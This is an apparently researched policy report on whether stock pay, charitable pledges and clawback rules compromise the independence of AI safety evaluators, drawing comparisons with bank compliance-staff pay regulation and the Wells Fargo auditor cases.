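Experiments can vary a person's pay while keeping everything else the same. In *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) compared managers paid in restricted stock, which they could not yet sell, with managers paid in stock they could sell at once. Those with unrestricted stock were less likely to report wrongdoing, possibly because they could keep quiet and sell their shares before the price fell.

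Research on executives suggests the same. *Managerial Incentives and Corporate Fraud* (Johnson, 2009) summarises a study which concluded that unrestricted stock can tempt executives into fraud because its holders bear the full loss when the price drops, while an option holder's loss stops once the option becomes worthless.

Anthropic's older options are an exception to that last point. When a share trades at $83, an option to buy it at $2.91 loses almost exactly as much as the share does if the price falls. A new option with an exercise price of $83 would gain value if the price rose. A fall would make it less likely to pay out, but it would have no immediate exercise value to lose.

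Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, found less cause for concern. They gave 211 people who had received stock options a story in which a division manager disguises expenses as assets. Options made up about 80% of yearly pay in the story, and participants rated their likelihood of reporting the manager through an anonymous website on a scale from one to seven. The option holders averaged 5.69 and a comparison group of 216 salaried workers averaged 5.85, a difference that could be due to chance.

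The comparison group was a poor control, however, because 57% of its members had held stock options at some time. Most people also say they would report fraud when they have nothing to lose. The experiment is more useful for comparing kinds of option, since the researchers assigned those at random. Willingness to report was highest, at 6.04, among people whose options were valuable and about to vest. This conflicts with the simplest version of the ownership effect, in which people with the most valuable equity would report least.

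### From accounting fraud to safety judgements

Most of this research concerns people who know about a fraud and have to decide whether to reveal it. Investors who believe a company's false accounts overvalue its shares, so a shareholder who reveals the fraud would lose money. Revealing a safety problem may not lower the share price. Investors might not care that a model can deceive its testers, or might welcome news that the company had found a dangerous fault before release.

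There is also little evidence on how a stake affects the judgement itself. An accountant who finds invented revenue knows it is fraud, but an evaluator who sees a model behave oddly in three tests out of 200 has to decide whether it means anything and whether to spend another month finding out. The ownership effect could influence both decisions without the evaluator noticing. It could also make a generous reading of a vague safety threshold look reasonable. An evaluator with this bias would report every finding honestly but reach fewer alarming conclusions, and a whistleblowing channel would not help.

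Even if an evaluator has no such bias, a large shareholding gives regulators and customers a reason to discount the evaluator's finding that a model is safe.

Safety staff differ from the people in these studies in ways that could reduce the effect. Colleagues expect them to find faults, and many chose the work because they fear what AI could do. But these studies involved modest sums or ordinary option grants, and none tested people with $10 million in a single stock.

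### Whether shareholders guard against disaster

Equity may also make staff more careful. A serious accident could end the company and make its shares worthless, so an evaluator who holds them for years has a financial reason to prevent one. This is the usual argument for paying employees in stock, and Scheetz and colleagues found some support for it. Participants who scored higher on a measure of self-interest were more willing to report fraud, perhaps because they wanted to stop it before it ruined the company and made their stock options worthless.

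The argument is weaker when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Limited liability means shareholders can lose the value of their shares but do not have to pay for any further damage. Suppose an AI company is worth $1.5 trillion and an early release would raise its value by 5%. The release might also cause a disaster that destroys the company and does $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. The next table shows how likely the disaster must be before the release becomes a bad bet.

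| Whose gains and losses count | Release is a bad bet if the chance of disaster exceeds |
|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0.6% |
| An evaluator's, who keeps all their shares | 4.8% |
| An evaluator's, who sells 45% after the price rises and before any disaster | 8.7% |
| An evaluator's, who sells everything in that time | No limit |

With $10 million of shares, the evaluator would gain $500,000 from the release and lose $10.5 million in a disaster. At a 2% chance of disaster, the evaluator gains on average from the release, while the world loses more than $150 billion. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the first two rows exists whenever a disaster would do much more damage than the company is worth.

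Early selling widens the gap. According to Fore, Anthropic's ordinary staff may sell 45% of their stock (the figure in the table) by the time the company has reported its 2026 results. The law on insider trading may not deter everyone. In the Scheetz experiment, 65% of participants whose options were about to vest said they would sell on discovering the fraud, and 85% of those asked knew that this was insider trading. An evaluator with only a vague worry about the next few years breaks no law by selling.

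Equity adds least to employees' incentive to prevent the worst disasters. Nolan notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An employee who would die in such a catastrophe already has a much better reason to prevent it than the value of their shares. Equity is more useful as an incentive to prevent accidents that would ruin the company but leave most other people unharmed, such as a security breach that drives away its customers.

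The case for long-term ownership is stronger for executives than for evaluators. A chief executive who must hold shares for ten years has some reason to turn down a risky release that would raise the share price this quarter. An evaluator's job is to tell that executive how risky the release is. Evaluators already have other reasons to do this well, and owning shares could bias their assessment.

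### Giving the shares away

Some employees plan to give much of their equity to charity, which would seem to remove their conflict of interest. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, according to Canelakes. The company matches pledged shares three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones.

An evaluator who gives away all their shares no longer gains personally when the price rises. But they may still want the gift to be large, and matching makes it larger. If a long-serving evaluator pledges $10 million of stock, the company adds another $30 million in stock. A 1% fall in the price then costs the evaluator's chosen charities $400,000. If the evaluator had kept the shares, the same fall would have cost them $100,000.

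Losing this money matters to someone who takes giving seriously. GiveWell, which assesses charities, estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so $400,000 could save about 80 people. The same reasoning also gives a strong reason to object, because an objection that reduced the chance of a catastrophe killing all eight billion people by one in ten million would save 800 lives on average. The charitable motive discourages objecting mainly when the evaluator is unsure whether the danger is real, because 80 lives are easier to picture than a one in ten million chance.

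Pledging stock to charity also gives colleagues a respectable argument for asking an evaluator to keep quiet. An evaluator might find it harder to resist an appeal on behalf of poor children than one on behalf of a colleague's personal wealth. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring in roughly $53 billion of matching shares at a price of $95. A 1% fall in the share price would take $760 million from the causes these employees support.

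Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns and which holds 5% of its shares for charitable use, strengthens this appeal. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition could come at about $124.50 a share and would be worth about $42 billion. A safety problem that kept the price just below that level could delay a very large donation.

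A pledge to give away equity must also be binding to remove the holder's personal interest. Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, but Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. Even if they keep it, each founder would retain about $4 billion in equity at the offer price and lose about $40 million if the share price fell 1%.

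Some large donors have gone further than a pledge. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund AI safety work among other causes, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The nonprofit's future spending still depends on Anthropic's share price while it holds the shares.

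The remaining conflict disappears once the charity sells the shares and puts the money elsewhere. An evaluator could arrange this by giving stock to a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants, and asking the fund to sell it immediately. Many of Anthropic's employees cannot do this yet because they may not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

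## Pay rules for compliance, risk and internal audit staff in banks

Unlike its external auditors, a bank's compliance officers, risk managers and internal auditors may own shares in the bank. European rules require banks to pay part of larger bonuses in shares or similar instruments. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have dealt with the resulting conflict of interest mainly by separating control staff's pay from the results of the departments they check.

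### Weak controls before the crisis

In 2009, the Financial Stability Forum, a group of national financial authorities that soon became the Financial Stability Board (FSB), published its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*. The paper cited several surveys in which over 80% of market participants believed that pay had helped dangerous risks build up, though few thought pay was the only cause.

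Boards had focused on the most senior executives' pay and left everyone else's to management. Personnel departments were often formally in charge of the pay system but had little real power. Bonuses depended heavily on bargaining between senior management and the heads of business units, and on what competitors were offering. Risk was seldom a main consideration. A risk manager who stopped a bad trade would have had no profit to cite in such bargaining.

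Supervisors had not worried much about this because they relied on strong, separate departments to restrain the staff who made loans. That worked while most of a bank's risk was in ordinary lending. The Financial Stability Forum concluded that as banks found more complicated ways to take risks, risk staff could no longer restrain the risk-takers by themselves. If bonuses rewarded risk strongly enough, it said, controls could be "overwhelmed, evaded, or captured by risk-takers".

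American regulators described the same problem in 2010. In their joint *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies*, the Federal Reserve and three other agencies warned that bonuses for short-term profit could strain the control functions of even well-managed banks and lead employees to give those functions inaccurate or incomplete information.

The Financial Stability Forum wanted control staff to have independence, authority and pay that matched their importance. It said their pay should not depend on the business areas they oversaw, and that front-line staff should have no influence over it. The Forum also said that tying their pay to short-term performance measures would compromise their independence, while low pay would make it harder to hire good people and could undermine control staff's authority.

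Control staff also affect traders' bonuses, because banks use control staff's estimates to adjust trading profits for risk. If a risk manager doubles the estimated loss on a position, the trader's bonus may shrink. A trading head with influence over the risk manager's bonus could retaliate by having it cut.

In September 2009 the FSB (2009) turned the principles into more specific standards. Banks were to set the pay of risk and compliance staff independently of other business areas, pay them enough to attract qualified people, and judge them mainly on how well they met the objectives of their own function.

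### European and British law

The European Union put these ideas into Article 92 of its Capital Requirements Directive, and the United Kingdom has similar rules. The next table compares them with the international texts of 2009.

| Requirement | International texts, 2009 | EU directive, as amended in 2024 | UK rules, as of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the units overseen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
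| Appropriate authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay high enough to attract good staff | Yes | Only in guidelines | Yes |
| Pay tied to the function's own objectives | Mainly | Yes | Yes |
| Board committee directly oversees the pay of | No specific control staff | Heads of risk management, compliance and internal audit | Senior officers in risk management and compliance |

The requirement on objectives in the EU text, as adopted by the Council of the European Union, is that banks pay control staff "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". A compliance officer who oversees the trading desk therefore cannot receive a bonus based on trading profits, but can receive one that depends partly on the profits of the whole bank, including the trading desk. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Control Functions*, the chapter of the British rulebook on this subject, also prohibits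 the first kind of bonus and allows the second.

The EU changed its rule on committee oversight in 2024. The earlier version, *Article 92 Remuneration policies*, required the remuneration committee to oversee the pay of "senior officers" in risk management and compliance, but not internal audit. The new version covers the heads of all internal control functions, including the chief internal auditor. However, a deputy head of compliance, who could count as a senior officer under the old wording, may lose the committee's direct oversight.

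EU countries have to write the directive into their own law. The amended version applied from 11 January 2026, but DLA Piper's *The Revised Capital Requirements Directive (CRD6)* (December 2025) reported that some countries had not yet passed the necessary legislation. British rules still follow the older EU wording, so they do not specifically require the committee to oversee the chief internal auditor's pay.

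In both systems, if a bank has no remuneration committee, the board's non-executive members provide this oversight. Either way, the law prevents executives from having final control over the pay of the most senior officers, who may have to oppose those executives' decisions.

### How a bank sets one compliance officer's bonus

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps national supervisors apply EU banking law consistently, explains how this should work in practice in its *Guidelines on sound remuneration policies under CRD* (2021). The guidelines cover pay packages from design to payment. Their strictest rules apply to staff who can materially affect a bank's risk, including the managers of control functions.

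A hypothetical head of compliance at a large European bank has a salary of €300,000 and can earn a bonus of up to €100,000.

The bank first decides how large the bonus may be compared with the salary. EU law generally limits a bonus to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agree. The EBA adds that control staff's pay should be "predominantly fixed", without giving a percentage. If this only means more than half of total pay, it matters mainly at banks whose shareholders have approved 200%, because the 100% limit already keeps the bonus to half or less. The EBA goes further by asking banks to consider a significantly lower ratio of bonus to salary for control staff than for the units they check. The head of compliance has a ratio of 33%, while a trading head at the same bank might have one of 100%.

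Pay counts as fixed only if it is permanent, set in advance, and not something the bank can change or take back at its discretion. The EBA treats some arrangements as attempts to get around these conditions. For example, a bank may not keep renegotiating a salary to match someone's performance. It also may not award a fixed number of shares as salary, because their value would change with the share price. An AI company's RSUs would not count as fixed pay for the same reason.

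Fixed pay protects the head of compliance because a hostile appraisal cannot reduce the €300,000 salary, and because an employee who can live comfortably without a bonus has less reason to chase one. The EBA makes the second point about all risk-taking staff, and says their salaries should be high enough for the bank to cut their bonuses to zero. A head of compliance who loses the whole bonus for objecting to something loses a quarter of that year's pay.

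The bank then sets the officer's objectives in writing. Under the EBA's guidelines, these should come mainly from the control function's work, and the officer should have some direct influence over the results. The guidelines' examples include the bank's capital ratio, the share of loans that borrowers have stopped repaying, and audit findings. The first two suit a credit-risk manager better than a head of compliance, who has little influence over whether borrowers repay. Audit findings are closer to the officer's work, but a target for the number of problems found would encourage the officer to look for minor ones, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

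The EBA says a control officer's bonus should not depend on the results of a business decision in which the control function took part, such as the approval of a new product. Suppose a trading desk needs the head of compliance to agree to a new product that should earn €50 million a year. The head of compliance should therefore neither get credit for the profits after approving it nor be marked down for the lost profits after refusing. Among the bank rules, this comes closest to covering an evaluator's decision on whether to support the release of an AI model.

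At the end of the year, somebody has to judge how well the officer did. Because much control work is hard to measure, the EBA sets conditions for using judgement:

- a written policy on what the judgement should consider
- full records of the final decision
- attention to the conflicts of interest of the person judging
- approval by a control function or someone at a higher level.

It also recommends checks such as a panel that includes staff from business units. Such a panel may work for traders' bonuses but would be a bad way to appraise a compliance officer, because its members could include people whose products the officer had rejected.

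Banks pay bonuses from a pool. In a top-down system, the bank sets one pool for the whole company and divides it between business units and control functions. In a bottom-up system, it bases each person's award on their appraisal and adds up the awards to get the pool, but it must still take the company's overall performance into account. The EBA expects the bank to record how it set both the pool and the individual awards.

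The remuneration committee directly oversees the head of compliance's final award because that officer heads a control function. The directive gives no such protection to the officer's subordinates. Their bonuses can depend on the officer, who may also be under pressure from the executives. A company that copied the bank rules exactly would protect the head of its safety team more than the evaluators who do the tests.

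### A bonus that still depends on the bank's results

Even if a bank follows all these pay rules, its head of compliance gains when the bank does well. The European Banking Authority (EBA) allows control staff's bonuses to depend "to some extent" on the results of the whole institution. Shrinking the bonus pool when profits fall has a similar effect, as does paying part of the bonus in shares.

Suppose the bank in the example makes a profit of €5 billion a year and puts 10% of it into the bonus pool, and that refusing the new product would reduce profits by 1%. If everyone's bonus also fell by 1%, the head of compliance would lose €1,000. If the head of compliance also held €150,000 of shares from earlier bonuses, a 1% fall in the share price would reduce their value by €1,500. The total loss of €2,500 is less than 1% of the head of compliance's yearly pay, and far less than the average Anthropic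 employee would lose from a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price.

The pool has a larger effect in a bad year. If profits halve and the pool shrinks in proportion, the officer's bonus falls from €100,000 to €50,000, however good the compliance work was that year. The FSB standards call for a considerable cut in total bonuses when a bank performs badly. An officer whose warnings management ignored could therefore get a smaller bonus because those warnings proved correct. The directive's rule on business areas would not prevent this, because the cut would apply to the whole bank.

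EU law generally requires a bank to pay at least half of a senior employee's bonus in shares or similar instruments. The European Banking Authority also wants banks to prevent senior staff and risk-takers from hedging their bonuses, for example by trading against the shares. This makes sense for traders, because the bank wants them to lose money when their bets go wrong, but it also removes one way for compliance officers to avoid the conflict of interest that the bank creates by paying them in shares.

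Banks have a legal way to avoid paying control staff in shares. EU countries may exempt bonuses from the share requirement if they are no more than €50,000 and no more than a third of a person's total pay. A bank could therefore raise a control officer's salary to €350,000 and cut the maximum bonus to €50,000. In a country with the exemption, the officer could still earn €400,000 without having to take any of it in shares. The bank would lose some flexibility, because it can't cut the salary after a bad year.

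The same guidelines are stricter about non-executive directors, who supervise management. To avoid conflicts of interest, the EBA says banks should generally pay them only fixed amounts, with no incentives based on the bank's performance. It allows exceptions but says any bonus should be tied to the directors' supervisory tasks. It does not apply the same restriction to the employees who give those directors much of their information about risk.

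In its guidance, the Federal Reserve argues that company-wide bonuses are unlikely to encourage most staff to take excessive risks, because a single employee can hardly affect the bonuses. The €1,000 in the example supports this. But the guidance excludes senior executives and others who can materially affect the whole organisation's risk, and a head of compliance who can block major products may belong in that group.

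Another defence of paying control staff in shares is that it gives them a reason to protect the bank. The Federal Reserve is more doubtful. Government deposit insurance and emergency lending protect American banks, so their shareholders may accept more risk than is safe for the bank. An officer who owns shares could have the same preference.

### Stricter rules for rating agencies

American rules for credit rating agencies address this gap more directly by barring an agency from linking its compliance officer's pay to the agency's financial performance. Rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the companies that issue the debt often pay for the ratings.

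Taken literally, this would rule out bonuses from a profit-based pool and pay in the agency's own shares. In the bank example, the head of compliance could still earn €100,000 for meeting compliance objectives, but a halving of profits could not reduce that amount. The rule is cheaper to follow than the bank rules because it covers far fewer people. An agency can pay one compliance officer differently without redesigning pay for hundreds of staff.

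Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the main professional body for internal auditors, the chief auditor's pay is a matter for the board as well as management. Unlike the rating agency rule, this covers who decides the pay rather than what can make it rise or fall. A chief auditor whose bonus was approved entirely by independent directors could still lose money by reporting something that lowers the share price.

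### The unfinished American bank rule

The United States has relied mainly on the 2010 guidance, under which bank pay should be compatible with effective controls and risk management. Supervisors can take enforcement action if a bank's pay arrangements threaten its safety. The guidance appears to have still been in use in late 2025, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank regulator, sought to renew the paperwork that goes with it (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2025).

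Congress had wanted firmer rules. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis, required six agencies to jointly restrict pay that encourages excessive risk-taking at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets.

The six agencies published a proposal in 2016 but never completed it. In May 2024 the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, announced that some of them had proposed the same text again. The Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not join, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). Martin Gruenberg, the FDIC's chairman, said the proposal would not advance without all six agencies.

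The Federal Register had never published the 2024 proposal because not all the agencies had approved it, according to *Withdrawal of Proposed Rules*, a memorandum by the FDIC's acting general counsel (Reed, 2025). In March 2025 the FDIC withdrew its staff's permission to publish it (FDIC, 2025). By September the SEC had moved the rule to its long-term agenda, according to The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025). KPMG's *Regulatory Agendas* (2026) also left it out of its July list of notable plans, though that list was selective. The law still requires the agencies to write the rule, but none of them appears to be close to doing so.

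### Whether the rules make control staff more effective

Supervisors can check some of these rules from a bank's documents, which show the ratio of bonus to salary, the written objectives and the committee's approval. They will find it much harder to tell whether a trading head's informal complaint led to a lower appraisal. The Financial Stability Forum expected some banks to respond to pressure from supervisors with policies that looked compliant but had little substance.

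The EU requires banks to carry out an independent internal review of their pay policies at least once a year, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) expects supervisors to examine the policies as well, including through inspections and meetings with staff. National supervisors must also tell the EBA whether they follow its guidelines and, if not, why. These checks can detect a missing approval or an excessive bonus, but they would reveal little about an officer who had decided not to object.

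In September 2009 the FSB decided to review how its members were carrying out the new principles, and it completed the review in March 2010. The review could establish whether countries had written rules, but after six months it was too early to tell whether those rules had changed what control staff were willing to say.

If pay gives control staff authority, as the Forum argued, banks that pay their chief risk officer well compared with other executives should take fewer dangerous risks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied this relationship using banks' own figures.

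Such comparisons are vulnerable to reverse causation. A cautious board may pay its chief risk officer well because it already wants to avoid dangerous loans. Raising the officer's pay at a reckless bank might achieve nothing, because the executives would still ignore the officer. The comparisons could also hide a real benefit of higher pay, because a bank with large and complicated risks may have to pay more for someone able to manage them.

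Comparing the same bank at different times only partly solves the problem, because after a scare a board may raise the chief risk officer's pay and cut risky lending in the same year. A better test would compare similar banks when a new law forced only some of them to change how they paid control staff. Even then, relative pay measures an officer's standing more than their independence. A chief risk officer with a large bonus in bank shares would have high relative pay but also a strong financial interest in the share price.

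Competition for staff may also limit how far any one bank can change its pay practices alone. The Financial Stability Forum found that market participants were pessimistic about reform unless it covered the whole industry worldwide. Some banks had already changed their practices, but the Forum thought they might feel safe doing so only because the crisis had weakened the job market. It expected competition for staff to force them back to the industry's usual terms in the longer run.

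## Malus and clawback

Banks pay part of a large bonus years after they award it, so that they can keep or recover the money if the work behind it turns out badly. Malus means reducing or cancelling deferred pay that has not yet vested. Clawback means recovering pay that has vested or reached the employee. Regulators designed both mainly for people who take risks with a bank's money, but the rules also cover the senior control staff who check them.

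### How much banks hold back

The deferral rules apply to "material risk takers", such as traders, top executives and the heads of control functions. The UK loosened its rules in October 2025 with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) policy statement *PS21/25* (2025). The next table compares the new British rules with the EU's.

| | EU | UK since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus deferred | At least 40%, or 60% if the bonus is particularly large | 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest |
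| Minimum deferral | Four years, or five for the top management of significant banks | Four years |
| Part paid in shares or similar instruments | At least half | At least half |
| Holding period for shares after they vest | Usually at least a year | None for deferred shares, a year for shares paid up front |
| Clawback period | The bank sets it, and it should cover the deferral and holding periods | Generally seven years from the award, and up to ten for senior managers under investigation |

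Higher-paid senior managers in the UK previously waited up to seven years to receive their full bonus, and then had to hold the shares for another six to 12 months, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. For some of them, nothing vested until the third year. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that banks could apply the new, shorter periods immediately, even to existing unvested awards.

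Many control staff in the UK can now avoid deferral altogether. A bank may exempt people from several pay rules, including deferral, if their total pay is no more than £660,000 and their bonus is no more than 33% of it. A head of compliance with a £300,000 salary and a £100,000 bonus would qualify. That bonus would be too large for the EU's exemption, which has a €50,000 limit.

A British bank is expected to consider malus after misbehaviour, a serious error, a major failure of risk management, or a sharp fall in the financial performance of the bank or the employee's unit. Clawback covers the same events except the fall in performance, so a bad year alone doesn't oblige anyone to repay money. EU law leaves each bank to write its own criteria, which must cover people responsible for significant losses and people who fall below required standards of fitness and propriety.

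### One bonus over six years

Suppose a British bank awards its head of trading a bonus of £1 million. The bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 (£264,000) and 60% of the remaining £340,000 (£204,000), a total of £468,000. It must also pay at least £500,000 in shares. The bank defers the £468,000 entirely in shares, and immediately pays £500,000 in cash and £32,000 in shares that the trader has to keep for a year. The deferred shares vest in four equal yearly parts, and the share price stays the same.

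| Time | What happens | Total received so far |
|---|---|---|
| Award | The bank pays £532,000 | £532,000 |
| End of year 1 | £117,000 vests | £649,000 |
| End of year 2 | £117,000 vests | £766,000 |
| Year 3 | The bank cancels half of the remaining £234,000 | £766,000 |
| Ends of years 3 and 4 | £58,500 vests each time | £883,000 |
| Year 6 | The bank demands repayment | Up to £883,000 at risk |

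In year three, internal auditors find that the trading desk repeatedly broke its risk limits. The bank freezes the trader's unvested shares while it investigates, as the PRA expects. It concludes that the trader ignored warnings, so it cancels unvested shares worth £117,000, which is known as malus.

In year six, new evidence shows that the trader also falsified records to hide the breaches. Everything has vested, so the bank has to use clawback. The seven-year period has not ended, so the bank can demand the full £883,000. But the trader has paid tax on the money and may have spent much of the rest, and the bank may have to sue to get it back. Malus needs only a decision by the bank, which makes it more useful against misconduct but also easier to abuse.

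The PRA also allows the bank to reduce variable pay from years other than the year of the breach, as long as that pay is still open to reduction. A trader with no unvested shares left from the year of the breach could therefore lose some from a later year.

### Clawback at American listed companies

American clawback law for listed companies deals with false accounts. Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers only the chief executive and the chief financial officer. If the company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, both must repay any bonus, incentive pay or equity pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts. They must also hand over any profit from selling the company's securities in those months. A federal court in Texas held in 2012 that this applies even to an executive who took no part in the misconduct.

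Rule 10D-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, covers more people and doesn't require misconduct. According to the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, the stock exchange rules that implement it require a company to recover excess incentive pay from current and former executive officers for the three financial years before a correction to its reported results. If an executive received a $1 million bonus based on reported revenue, and the corrected revenue would have earned only $700,000, the company must recover $300,000. Nasdaq's version, set out in the Federal Register, requires each company to have a written policy and to recover the money reasonably promptly.

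Rule 10D-1 applies only to pay that depends on a financial measure, such as revenue or the share price. It doesn't cover ordinary RSUs and options, which vest with time. An executive who released a model after hiding evidence that it was dangerous could therefore keep all their pay under both laws, as long as the company's accounts were correct. Most safety staff are not executive officers, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

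As a Nasdaq company, Anthropic must have a policy for recovering pay after an accounting correction. Its status as a "controlled company" exempts it from some of the exchange's governance rules, but not from this one. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the contracts filed with the company's prospectus. The list includes equity and severance plans but no separate clawback policy. Companies normally file that policy with their annual report, and Anthropic's first is due in 2027. The equity plans could also contain their own recovery terms.

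Rijo reports one forfeiture term, under which Anthropic's staff lose their special voting stock if they join a competitor. That stock has no economic rights, so an evaluator who moved to OpenAI would lose a vote but no money.

### The Wells Fargo auditors

The best argument for exposing control staff to clawback is that they otherwise lose no pay for staying silent. In the 2010s, employees at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts without customers' consent to meet sales targets. The bank's auditors and risk officers were supposed to catch this, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency brought charges against several of them in January 2020.

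In January 2025 the OCC (2025) ordered David Julian, the former chief auditor, to pay $7 million and Paul McLinko, a former executive audit director, to pay $1.5 million. It ordered Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer for the bank's retail business, to pay $10 million and banned her from the industry. The OCC found that between 2013 and 2016 Anderson had failed to "credibly challenge" the bank's incentive pay programme. An evaluator who let a dangerous model pass without proper scrutiny could face the same accusation.

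The auditors eventually paid far less. McLinko went to a federal appeals court the day after the decision, arguing that the OCC had made procedural errors and acted too late, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Wells Fargo Executive Appeals $1.5 Million OCC Penalty* (2025). In April the OCC (2025) announced settlements that ended both auditors' appeals. Julian agreed to pay $100,000 and McLinko $50,000, and both accepted personal orders about their future conduct. Radical Compliance's *Fines Cut for Ex-Wells Fargo Execs* puts the reduction at more than 90%, and Julian's was almost 99%. Anderson was still fighting the penalty and the ban that July, according to Jarvis's *OCC Defends Ex-Wells Fargo Exec's $10M Fake Accounts Fine* (2025).

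A regulator imposed these fines, not an employer through clawback, but they show how much an expected penalty for silence can shrink. An Anthropic employee with the estimated median holding would lose as much from a 1% fall in the share price as Julian finally paid.

Even the threat of a severe clawback may not outweigh the financial risk of objecting. The evaluator in the earlier hypothetical, with $3 million unvested and $2 million vested but unsold, faces an expected cost of $783,000 for speaking up. Suppose the company would take the whole $5 million if the evaluator kept quiet and the problem later came out. With a 5% chance of that, silence costs $250,000 on average, about a third as much as objecting. The two costs would be equal only if the chance of discovery and punishment rose to about 16%.

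The threat of clawback works better against outright deception than against lenient judgment. Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme with two checkers relies on penalizing a checker whose false report the other exposes. An evaluator who deletes a failed test leaves evidence that a second evaluator could find, but one who interprets an ambiguous result too kindly may leave none.

### How clawback can punish dissent

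A company that can reclaim pay for "poor judgement" can use that clause against an evaluator who delays a profitable release. People may never know whether the evaluator's warning was right, because a company that follows it doesn't find out what the model would have done without the delay.

Clawback also puts at risk money that an employee could otherwise treat as safe. If the employer can demand back the proceeds of old share sales at any time in the next seven years, those savings offer much less protection if the employee loses their job, and a careful person may hesitate to spend them.

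An investigation can do much of its harm to an evaluator's independence before anyone reaches a finding. If an AI company adopted the PRA's expectation that awards be frozen during an investigation, an evaluator with $1 million vesting each year would receive none of it during a 12-month inquiry. Executives who suspected the evaluator of leaking could start such an inquiry, and the evaluator would have a strong reason to settle quickly on the company's terms.

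Julian's account shows how much a checker's treatment can depend on who runs the company. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he says he spent about a year on paid leave because senior leaders saw him as part of the solution to the scandal, and that a new chief executive then decided he should retire. The bank declined to comment, so this is only his account.

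Julian also said that he made his 2018 statement to the OCC with the benefit of hindsight. Hindsight matters for any clawback that depends on whether somebody should have objected, because three odd results out of 200 look like an obvious warning after an accident but may have looked like noise on the day of the test.

Evaluators who expect to be judged this way might protect themselves by objecting to most releases. Suppose a team used to object to two releases in 20, and one of the two was dangerous. If it now objects to 15, it is less likely to miss a dangerous one, but the board learns much less from each objection. Executives would also find it easier to ignore the team.

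### Trigger, decision-maker, proof and appeal

Whether pay recovery serves accountability or is used against critics depends largely on what triggers it, who decides on it, what that person must prove and where the employee can appeal. The next table compares three existing systems with the power OpenAI held over vested units until 2024.

| | Trigger | Who decides | What they must show | Appeal |
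|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank clawback | Misbehaviour, serious error or a major failure of risk management | The bank | Reasonable evidence | Under the bank's own policy, then in court |
| Nasdaq rule | A correction to the accounts | The company, which generally has to recover the money | The amount of excess pay, with no need to prove fault | In court |
| OCC penalty | Unsafe or unsound banking practices | The head of the agency, after a hearing | That the person's conduct met the legal test | To a federal appeals court |
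| OpenAI's former terms | Refusal to sign a release, or harm to the company's interests | OpenAI | A missing signature, or its own good-faith view | In court, after the loss |

The Nasdaq rule leaves the least room for retaliation, because an executive cannot invent a correction to the accounts to punish a critic, while UK bank clawback leaves much more. Banks asked the PRA for clearer guidance on what counts as a reasonable reduction and how serious an event must be, but the PRA declined, saying a fixed threshold would limit the banks' discretion. That discretion makes sense for trading losses, which can take many forms, but an evaluator would need to know in advance that an unwelcome finding could never count as a serious error.

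A narrower trigger would solve much of the problem. Others can verify whether someone falsified a result, destroyed evidence or took a payment to hide a finding, and none of these acts is a form of dissent. Failing to challenge a release is much harder to define, since an evaluator may have raised the problem informally and accepted a plausible answer.

Who decides matters most when the facts are disputed. A chief executive whose release the evaluator opposed has an obvious conflict of interest. Independent directors have less of one, though they may have approved the release themselves and may own shares. Even a public agency may not satisfy the accused. McLinko's lawyer complained to Banking Dive about the OCC's in-house process and looked forward to "judges who don't work for the agency". An evaluator has more reason than McLinko to distrust a process that the employer designed and runs.

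The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Under its old terms, OpenAI had to prove very little. If a company had to prove that an evaluator knew a result was false, evaluators who made honest mistakes would keep their deferred pay. Some dishonest evaluators would also keep theirs, because it is hard to prove what someone knew.

An appeal protects people only if they can afford to use it. An evaluator who has lost both salary and savings may be unable to pay a lawyer for two years, so someone other than the company would have to hold the money until the appeal ended. The four safeguards matter less when the target is a leader who retaliates against safety staff, because such a leader usually has more power and money to fight back.

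### Whether deferral makes people more careful

The theory gives only qualified support to long deferral. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a bank that pays a manager to control risk. The regulator can make the bank pay the bonus later, but the bank still decides how strongly to reward the manager for being careful. Most people value money less if they have to wait for it, so compulsory deferral makes bonuses a more expensive way to motivate them.

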